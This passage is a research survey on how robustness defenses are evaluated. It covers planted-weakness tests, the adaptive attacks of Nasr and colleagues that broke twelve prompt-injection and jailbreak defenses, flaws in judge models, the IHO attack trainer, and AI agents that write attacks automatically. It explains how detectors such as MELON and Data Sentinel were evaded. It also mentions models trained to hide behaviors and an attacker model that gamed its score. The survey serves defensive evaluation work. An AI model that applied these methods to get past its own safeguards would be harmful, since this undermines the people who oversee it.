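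The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defense scored $p = 0.04$. At that value, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.04, so the evaluation provides almost no evidence. If $p$ were 0.99, the odds would rise by a factor of 100.

But the test measures $p$ for planted examples, and natural ones may be harder to find. A high score shows that the attack can find failures like the planted one, but the defense may have other kinds of weaknesses, so Zimmermann and colleagues call passing a necessary condition for a good evaluation. Pintor and colleagues make a similar point about their alarms, comparing them to software tests that find known faults but don't prove a program free of bugs.

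A low score is more informative, but the planted example may be harder to find than natural ones, which is why the four stronger attacks could fail the test and still break their defenses. The adversarial examples they found are still valid. A low score only means that an attack's failure to find adversarial examples isn't reliable evidence that none exist.

As with Sabre, a reviewer can still reject an evaluation without knowing how to break the defense. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to rejecting a mathematical proof by pointing out a faulty line, which doesn't disprove the theorem.

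### A unit test made of perturbed graphs

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, propose a test of the defense itself. Graph neural networks classify items, such as papers in a citation network, using the links between them. An attacker adds or removes a limited number of links before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion).

The researchers surveyed 49 defenses and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Designers usually relied on transfer attacks built on an undefended network. Before running any experiments, the researchers divided the defenses into categories and picked seven, usually choosing the most cited in a category. They then wrote custom attacks for these seven. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended network.

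The researchers describe their method in six steps, from understanding the defense to tuning the attack's settings. Getting a first working attack took from half an hour of work for one defense to three days for SVD-GCN. The hard part with SVD-GCN was finding a usable replacement for a step that simplifies the graph and makes the gradients unstable.

They released the altered graphs from all these attacks as a "unit test", programmers' term for a small automatic check. A designer runs a new defense on each graph. If even one graph removes the defense's advantage, the defense is not robust, and nobody has to design an attack to show it. This is a stronger conclusion than one can draw from a failed planted test, which shows only that the evaluation can't be trusted.

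Passing is weaker evidence, because the graphs are a static attack. The researchers show this by considering what would have happened if SVD-GCN were new and the collection had no graphs made for it. They score robustness on a scale where 0 is no better than ignoring the links and 1 is perfect accuracy.

| Attack on SVD-GCN | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph made for another model | 0.14 | 0.25 |
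| Graph made for SVD-GCN | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On the graphs made for other models, the undefended network's lowest scores were 0.10 and 0.26. Its evasion score under direct attack was 0.21. SVD-GCN would have seemed about as robust as that network or slightly more so, even though an attack designed for it could remove nearly all its robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore treat the collection as a minimum test for a defense to pass before adaptive evaluation begins.

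### Language models with planted weaknesses

Language-model evaluations need a test of attack strength too. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) examines a model trained to resist prompt injection. A standard attack that uses gradients to choose a string of text became less effective as training progressed. The researchers attacked saved copies from successive stages of training, starting each search from the string that had worked on the previous copy. This produced a string that worked on the finished model, so the standard attack's failure had not shown that the model was safe.

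Jailbreaks and prompt injections still seem to have no established equivalent of the planted test, in which evaluators plant a failure in the defended model and their own attack must find it. Several projects include parts of such a test. For a contest described in *Competition Report* (2024), the organizers trained five language models to drop their safeguards whenever a prompt contained a secret string, and contestants searched for the strings. Some came very close, and one found a string exactly. Only one string in the twelve submissions produced worse behavior than the planted one.

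*ToxScreen* (2026) also plants triggers, to test methods for detecting tampered models. It counts a search as successful only if the search recovers the planted trigger, and treats other high-scoring strings as false positives. A robustness evaluator would instead need to count any prompt that makes the defense fail as a successful attack.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of models with planted flaws, and it is designed for auditing. It contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

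These scores depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Average success was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where most of the tools made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. A test that planted weaknesses for jailbreak attacks to find would probably have both problems, so a score from one kind of planted weakness would be hard to interpret.

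Another option is to use known, real flaws. *AgentXploit* (2026) collects 72 disclosed vulnerabilities in software for AI agents and tests whether an automated auditor can rediscover them without being given their locations. A separate program checks each result. The test measures how well an auditor finds known flaws, but doesn't show whether its attack would work on a newly defended agent.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial and open-source services that attack AI agents automatically. Its benchmark has 46 scenarios in 10 real applications, and independent checks establish whether each attack worked. In two preliminary trials, a service called Promptfoo failed to extract a password-like key from a coding agent in ten messages, but got confidential figures from an office assistant in five. Zhou and colleagues note that when a service finds nothing, the agent may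 have resisted or the service may have been too weak. Their scenarios specify the attacker's goal and permitted actions but don't have to include an attack known to work, so either explanation could account for the failure against the coding agent.

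## Twelve language-model defenses and the search for a standard jailbreak attack

AutoAttack relies on a numerical limit on the attacker and on labels that a program can check. Jailbreaks and prompt injections have no such limit, and whether a jailbreak succeeded is a matter of judgment. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models made problems of attack and defense harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of work may produce little progress.

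### What changes with language

An attacker can change a pixel slightly by following the gradient, but tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads, can only be replaced with other tokens. The gradient can indicate which token to replace, but it is often wrong. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), by default takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a string of about 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as close to random and note that people were still finding stronger attacks than programs were.

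GCG also needs an objective, which is usually to maximize the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. A model can begin that way and then refuse, so this objective is not a consistent loss in the sense Tramèr and colleagues defined for image attacks.

The limit $\epsilon$ made sense for images because the correct label depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so it is not an attack. The goal of a jailbreak is output that the model should never produce, whatever the input, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. But some prompts produce harmful text without revealing a weakness, such as a request to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplies. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such prompts.

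Dropping the limit also removes a useful sanity check, that an image attack with no limit must succeed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't work for language models, since attacks on them are already unlimited and the automated ones still often fail. A successful jailbreak also isn't guaranteed to exist, because a model that refused every request would withstand all of them.

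Researchers use judge models because "harmful" has no formal definition, but these models can make scores unreliable. Rando and colleagues note that an attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so its success goes uncounted. A defense may also contain a filter similar to the judge. In the extreme case, it blocks its own answers with the same judge and gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses. Prompt injection is easier to score because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file, but researchers must first build a realistic environment for the agent.

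Finally, many of the systems that matter most are closed. An evaluator who sends prompts to a commercial service may be testing a model and several hidden filters, and the company may change any of them without notice. Developers often patch a system once someone reports an attack, which protects users but prevents anyone from repeating the measurement.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that researchers are finally working on real security problems, after studying a toy version with images. They accept that demonstrating attacks on real systems is valuable even when nobody can quantify the harm. For scientific progress, they recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions, like the one $\epsilon$ provided for images. They mention limiting jailbreaks to prefixes of a fixed length as one possibility.

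### The twelve defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defenses of four kinds.

| Group | Defenses | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | add wording that keeps the model on its task or makes it refuse |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | train the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | use a separate detector to block suspicious text |
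| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | run a hidden test that an injected instruction would disturb |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the defenses. They tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, calendars and chat, and some of the data it reads contains hostile instructions. The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with Nasr and colleagues' automated search, for one defense from each group and for undefended models.

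| Model | Defense | Fixed attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 35% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% |

The last row shows most clearly why defenses shouldn't be evaluated with fixed attacks. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defense, so any defense tested this way on that model would have appeared perfect. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

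PIGuard held up better than most, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits most of their results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a larger budget to raise that rate, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

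They also left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data. Their attacks were bound to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text could no longer affect which actions the agent took. Such defenses work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful. To test them fairly, an evaluator would have to understand the defense well enough to pick scenarios in which the plan does depend on the data.

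### One loop in four versions

Nasr and colleagues describe a loop common to most existing attacks rather than inventing a new one. The loop proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates how it proposes the next candidates. They ran four versions of it.

The gradient version is GCG, which the researchers used only on RPO. They generally do not recommend it because gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model sends a candidate attack to the defended system, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each target, and training then updates its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The search version does not change the attacker's weights. It keeps a collection of past attempts, gives some of them to a language model with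 their feedback, and prompts it for better ones, using up to 800 queries. In the human version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The search is close to a procedure that others could run. The researchers applied it to all eight AgentDojo defenses without tuning its settings. Against the filters, they also passed the detector's confidence score back to the attacker, a small adaptation that a written instruction could cover.

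The reinforcement learning version needed more manual work. The researchers gave the attacker model the method section of each defense's paper and wrote a scoring function for each defense. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and flags an injection if the model fails to repeat it. An attack therefore has to redirect the main model while the second model still repeats the key. The score added a term for each aim, with the key term weighted 1.5 times as much as the other.

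A poorly designed score can ruin the attack. Against StruQ, the attacker could choose both the prompt and the phrase it was trying to make the model say. It learned to repeat a phrase many times in the prompt, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This earned a high score without testing the defense, so the researchers checked all successful attacks by hand.

The "score" step of the loop requires an objective that a program can optimize to defeat a particular defense. Finding that objective was the hardest part of several of the thirteen evaluations of 2020. AgentDojo's designers had already done much of this work by writing programs that check whether an attack succeeded. The loop is nearly a procedure for tasks of that kind, but elsewhere it is an outline, and the evaluator still has to define the score and decide which version of the loop to run.

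Nasr and colleagues hold that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This is the familiar point that failed attacks never establish robustness, but it is incomplete as an instruction, because a team that makes little effort will also fail to prove that the defense is broken. To partly fill this gap, they advise designers to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, since designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and to release it in a form that outsiders can easily query. They also warn against treating their automated attacks as targets for new defenses to beat.

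### People and programs on the same scenarios

The human competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them. In each scenario, at least one human participant succeeded, even though the organizers did not tell participants that a defense might be present.

This comparison favors the humans in one respect, because up to about 500 people attempted each scenario independently, while the search ran once. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results varied a lot between runs. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

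The search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual, and much worse than a crowd. Running it longer might not close the gap, because it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Several independent runs might help more, because they would add some of the variety that a crowd has.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense in such a contest, because participants differ in skill, put different amounts of effort into different challenges, and sometimes submit the same thing repeatedly. On one Slack task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Spotlighting helped the attackers.

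### What feedback adds

A search makes more attempts than a fixed attack and learns from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured both effects. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password or by giving a particular vendor a score of at least 70 in an audit. A program checks the answer instead of a judge model. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can see all earlier rounds, while the defender sees only the current one.

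Three models played both roles in 945 contests. The researchers scored the same transcripts twice, counting successes in the first round only and then in all rounds, so the models, scenarios and scoring rules were the same both times.

| Defender | First round only | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues give a slightly different range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract on the conference's website. In either version, an evaluator who stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the 15-round figures are also underestimates.

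An attacker with 15 attempts might succeed more often than an attacker with one because it learns from feedback or because it has more chances. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts on three scenarios, with or without access to their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests and attackers without it won none, so at least in those scenarios, extra attempts didn't help without feedback.

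The researchers also replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same defender, but in only 11.8% against a different one. A benchmark built from attacks that succeeded on one model may therefore greatly overstate the robustness of another.

Other choices in the protocol also changed the result. For each defender, pooling the successes of all three attacker models gave 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone, although the pool had three times the budget. Giving the defender memory of the conversation cut the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% on three scenarios. A written evaluation procedure for language models would have to specify the attacker model, the number of rounds and what memory each side has. Most of these settings have no close counterpart in image evaluations.

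### "Adapting" instead of "adaptive"

If feedback accounts for much of an attack's strength, a program that learns from feedback might become a standard jailbreak attack, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, posted in June 2026, proposes such a program, called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO).

The proposal depends on distinguishing "adaptive" attacks from "adapting" ones. A person designs an adaptive attack for a particular defense, as in the work of 2018 and 2020. The researchers consider such attacks too laborious to be practical at scale for language models, and they criticize Nasr and colleagues for manual adaptation, unreleased code and heavy computation. They aim instead for an adapting attack, which adjusts itself using signals from the target and needs no redesign for each defense.

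IHO has an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker is a language model that writes short prompts for a list of harmful requests. The target answers the prompts, and the judge, a model called StrongREJECT, gives each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. IHO then pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and trains the attacker to prefer the high-scoring prompts. The improved attacker writes new prompts, and the cycle repeats six times. IHO needs no access to the target beyond its answers, so it can attack a closed system or a model protected by filters.

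Suppose the list contains $m$ requests. For request $b_i$, the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it with $y_i$, and the judge gives that answer the score $h(b_i, y_i)$. The training looks for attacker weights $\theta$ that make the average expected score as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(b_i, y_i)\big]$$

The expectation is an average over the random choices that the attacker and the target make when they write.

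The table shows the share of requests for which each attack succeeded at least once in 512 attempts. An attempt counts as a success if it scores above 0.8. The second column gives the best of seven other attacks for each target.

| Target | Best other attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no added defense | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, no added defense | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 32% | 62% |
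| Circuit Breakers with a detector | 13% | 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 42% | 57% |

IHO has an advantage over other attacks when there is a defense to adapt to. The researchers also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider adds an undisclosed filter. IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and a version trained on a different model succeeded on 92.5%, compared with 22.5% and 27.5% for two other attacks. The researchers had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for this kind of testing.

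These results make IHO a serious candidate for a standard attack, but it has two weaknesses that AutoAttack lacks. First, its success rate depends on an arbitrary threshold. Defining success as a score above 0.5 raises IHO's rate against Circuit Breakers from 62% to 100%. Second, IHO is trained to raise its average score, which doesn't always raise its success rate. An attacker that scores 0.5 on every request has a higher average than one that scores 0.9 on half of them and 0 on the rest, but only the second ever passes 0.8. Something like this seems to have happened when the researchers trained a different attacker model with the same method. Its average score on the training requests against Circuit Breakers rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but its success rate fell. The researchers suspect it learned to ask for milder things.

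The word "adapting" also omits the attacker's knowledge of a defense's design, which mattered against MELON, one of the twelve defenses. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search reached a 76% success rate using feedback alone. Once they gave it a full description of MELON, it quickly found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Knowledge of the design, which IHO doesn't use, therefore exposed failures that feedback had missed.

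### How judge models mislead

A judge that is wrong only occasionally can still ruin a measurement when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose the judge wrongly calls a harmless answer harmful with probability $\varepsilon$, and the attack never really succeeds. The chance that it appears to succeed at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

if the errors are independent. With an error rate of 1%, an attack that makes one attempt per request appears to succeed on 1% of requests, and one that makes 512 appears to succeed on over 99%.

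In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared judge models' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 answers collected from four models under five kinds of attack. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the type of harm. Much of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request, came from false positives.

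The coin-flip comparison covers only answers that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, because the researchers labeled only those to save labor. People agreed with StrongREJECT on just 1,437 of them. Judges would presumably do much better on all answers together, since most are plain refusals. But attack success rates depend on the answers that a judge marks as harmful, so errors there matter most.

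The IHO paper reports a smaller check of the same kind, and its finding that judges can overstate success by up to 213% comes from a single extreme case with a small sample. Against Circuit Breakers, an earlier attack called Inpainting had a success rate of 36.7% according to StrongREJECT and 11.7% according to a human annotator. The annotator was one of the researchers, who labeled all 65 answers that the judge had marked as harmful and did not know which attack had produced each one.

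When there are too many positives to label, evaluators can estimate the judge's precision $\hat{p}$, the share of its positives that people confirm, from a sample. If request $z$ produced $K_z$ positives, the corrected success rate over $B$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{z=1}^{B}\big[1 - (1-\hat{p})^{K_z}\big]$$

If a judge's precision is 22%, a request with one positive counts as 0.22 of a success, and a request with ten counts as 0.92. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several positives for each request. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent, so it corrects too little when the judge makes the same mistake on ten similar answers.

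IHO still did better than the other attacks after this correction. But the judge that scored IHO was also used to train it, so its prompts may exploit that judge's mistakes. The researchers therefore used a second judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, to rescore the answers to requests that were not used in IHO's training. The table compares IHO with Inpainting, the untrained attack it starts from.

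| Target and judge | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers, StrongREJECT | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers, HarmBench | 50% | 60% |
| Continuous adversarial training, StrongREJECT | 23% | 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training, HarmBench | 28% | 53% |

By both judges' scores, IHO's training made the attack much stronger against continuous adversarial training. Against Circuit Breakers, the gain is 47 points by one judge's scores and 10 by the other's. The researchers conclude that judge exploitation has a limited effect, and their human labels support this, but the size of the improvement against Circuit Breakers remains uncertain.

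Another remedy is to avoid requests that are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes with ReliableBench, a set of requests on which judges are more consistent. ReliableBench improves reliability by narrowing what the test covers, as RobustBench does with its conditions on image defenses.

### Guidelines for language-model evaluations

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which became an ICML 2026 position paper, is the nearest equivalent for language models of the 2019 checklist. It describes errors in the choice of prompts, the attack and the scoring, and recommends a remedy for each.

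| Recommendation | Error it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use larger sets of prompts and report uncertainty | chance differences look like real ones | 75 successes on 150 prompts fit a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58% |
| Test on the whole dataset | results on different selections are not comparable | some papers used only 40 or 50 prompts |
| Standardize and document technical details | small differences change the result | the same attack on the same model scored 71% to 85% |
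| Compare attacks at equal cost or equal success | default settings make an attack look inefficient | GCG often needs far fewer steps than its default |
| Report refusals of harmless requests | a defense can look safe by refusing too much | a model refuses to explain how to pop a balloon |
| Sample several answers to each prompt | the single most likely answer may be unusually safe | some models give in after many identical requests |
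| Use several judges and check about 100 answers by hand | judges favor some models and attacks | two judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks |

The technical details are easy to overlook. In one experiment by Beyer and colleagues, mishandling a single invisible whitespace token at the start of GCG's target answer lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. A designer who made this mistake would report that the defense was more robust than it is, and could not see the error in the printed output.

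They also ask researchers to distinguish attacks that test one finished prompt from attacks that succeed if any of many attempts works. A direct comparison favors the second kind, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to wrongly record a success.

Most of these recommendations are easier to follow and verify than the 2019 item on adaptive attacks. A reviewer can see whether a paper reports a confidence interval or names its judges. But they mainly make results less noisy and easier to compare, and the paper's concluding list doesn't include designing an attack for the defense under test. Beyer and colleagues describe a case where that matters. R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, also resisted other attacks that try to elicit the same opening words. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt and relies much less on those words. A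 larger dataset and a better judge would have made the measurement of R2D2's resistance to GCG more precise, but would not have revealed this weakness.

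## Programs and AI agents that design the attack

The 2019 checklist, AutoAttack and the guidelines for language models all rely on a person to design an attack for the particular defense under test. Since 2021, researchers have tried to automate this work, first with programs that search over known techniques and later with AI agents that read code and write new attacks. If such a program worked well enough, "adapt the attack to the defense" would become a step that anyone with enough computing power could carry out.

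### A search over known techniques

Experts build adaptive attacks largely from reusable parts, according to Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack or A³, searches for a good combination of three kinds of part:

- **Changes to the network.** The tool can delete any layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, either by passing the gradient through unchanged or by training one of two small networks to imitate the layer.
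- **Loss functions.** The tool chooses a formula, decides whether to apply it to logits or probabilities, and aims at either a particular wrong class or any wrong class. One option is to match the logits of a clean image from another class, which is how Tramèr and colleagues broke The Odds are Odd.
- **Attack algorithms.** There are eight, including PGD and the ones in AutoAttack, each with its own settings. The tool can add random restarts or EOT and run several attacks in sequence.

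If $t$ is a change to the network and $s$ is an attack with its loss function, the tool turns an image $x$ into

$$x' = s(x,\ t(f)), \qquad \text{which succeeds if } D(x, x') \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The attack runs on the changed network $t(f)$, but the tool tests the result on the real defense $f$. Deleting a layer can therefore make the search easier without producing false successes.

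Trying every combination would take far too long, so the tool first tests each possible change to the network with one standard attack and keeps the best change. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for the images on which the earlier ones failed. For each place in the sequence, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, using the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. It retests the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, then keeps the winner. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images for each place, whereas testing all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600.

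### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defenses, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so it could handle non-differentiable parts. On ten defenses, A³ found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0 to 50.8% of images. On the other 14, the two tools did about equally well, and A³'s attacks typically ran twice as fast.

Yao and colleagues also compared A³ with attacks that experts had designed by hand for three defenses. The search space didn't include the main technique of any of the three expert attacks, so A³ had to find another way to attack each defense. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

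| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The ideal test of a written procedure would have a program and skilled attackers try to break the same defense, and this comparison comes close. Of the three defenses, the program came within about three percentage points of the experts on two and beat them on the third. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the program found a weak version of PGD that worked because it didn't produce the overconfident predictions that the detector flags. The experts had instead searched along a line between two images.

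The results depended on how long the program could search. The 26.87% figure for Stutz and colleagues' detector comes from a sequence of eight attacks. With the usual three, the figure was 39.54%, a worse result than the hand-designed attack achieved. On another k-Winners-Take-All network, A³ lowered AutoAttack's figure of 64.91% by only 1.35 points under its normal time limit. When each attack could take up to 30 seconds per image, the figure fell to 17.70%. The largest gains in the experiment came on these two defenses, and both required a longer search than the tool's standard one.

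On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, A³ lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points, and all the attacks it found were variations of APGD. This fits the earlier evidence that an attacker has little to adapt to in such models.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their search space is incomplete. They describe finding truly new attacks as "a highly creative process that is currently out of reach" for full automation, and expect experts to keep adding parts. A³ can match a clean image's logits because experts had already used that technique and someone added it to the search space. Like a checklist, the search space contains only techniques that were known when it was last updated.

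A different method, from 2022, is also called A³, short for Adaptive Auto Attack. It makes a standard attack faster by choosing better starting points and spending less time on images that seem hard to attack. It does not search for a new loss function or change the network.

### AutoAdvExBench: a paper, its code and no further help

An AI agent that can read a defense's code and write its own attack isn't restricted to a list of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. The agent gets a paper describing a defense, the defense's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and it has to return altered versions of the images, using any attack. The defense counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half.

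The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 exercises. The exercises are known defenses, rewritten for a Google self-study course to be as easy to analyze as possible. In their preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report identifying 211 suitable papers with public code, but most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, and they ended up with 46 papers.

The final version of the paper reports a large gap between the two sets.

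| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Success on the exercises' tidy code was evidently a poor predictor of success on research code.

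In the preprint, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers divided the job into four steps that a human attacker would follow. The table shows where an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck, giving the number of real defenses on which it completed each step.

| Step | Defenses, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
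| Make the defense differentiable | 22 |
| Attack successfully with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack successfully with many gradient steps | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before the agent had a gradient to follow, often because of ordinary programming problems. Many defenses alter the image with complicated custom code that the agent couldn't convert into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

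The other 11 failures have more to do with adaptive evaluation, because the agent had a gradient but following it didn't lead to adversarial examples. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable part with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found a correct fix, although the standard remedies had been public since 2018. Giving the agent a published attack on the same defense didn't significantly raise its success rate.

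These scores are out of date, since the newest model on the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main obstacle was programming, and agents have since become much better at it, so 37% is not a good estimate of what they can do in late 2026. The benchmark's definition of success is also lenient for an evaluation. A defense with 80% ordinary accuracy counts as broken once an attack lowers its accuracy to 39%, even if a better attack would have lowered it to zero.

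### Claudini: rewriting the attack algorithm

The agents in *Claudini* have a narrower job. They write optimization algorithms like GCG. The string that such an algorithm attaches to the prompt is called a suffix, and every algorithm tries to minimize the same loss:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid C(x),\ t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_T$ is the exact output the attacker wants, and $C(x)$ is the full prompt with suffix $x$ in it. The loss falls as the model gives this output a higher probability.

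An agent starts with the code and results of 33 published methods. It writes a new method, tests it, studies the result and repeats the cycle, usually for about 100 experiments. Every method gets the same amount of computation, so a method can't score better just by running longer. The researchers then test the finished methods on targets the agent never saw.

One of the models attacked was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Two agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked separately, each developing its methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested these methods on 40 other requests.

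| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on new requests | Success on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, the best published method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best method from run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best method from run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The other model was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. The agents' best methods made it output a word of the attacker's choice in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded 82% of the time, after a program had tuned its settings.

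This second result is weaker evidence of automated adaptation than it looks. The agents never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection. They developed their methods by forcing three unrelated models to output random tokens. The attack isn't adaptive by Athalye and colleagues' definition, because the algorithm was finished before anyone used it against the defense. The attack needed only a better general-purpose optimizer, which suggests that earlier tests of the defense had used weak ones.

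The margin over published methods also changed between versions of *Claudini*. The earlier version reported success rates for the best published methods of at most 10% on the safeguard model and 56% on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 48% and 82% now. Part of the change must come from the evaluation itself, since an appendix still gives 40% for the method that now scores 75%. Anyone who relied on the earlier figures would have greatly overestimated how well both models resist published attacks.

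### Mostly recombined ideas

The agents depended heavily on the library they started with. In the random-token task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it had all 33 methods, but got no lower than 2.12 when it had only GCG and an internet connection. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. With the smaller library, Opus 4.6 found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

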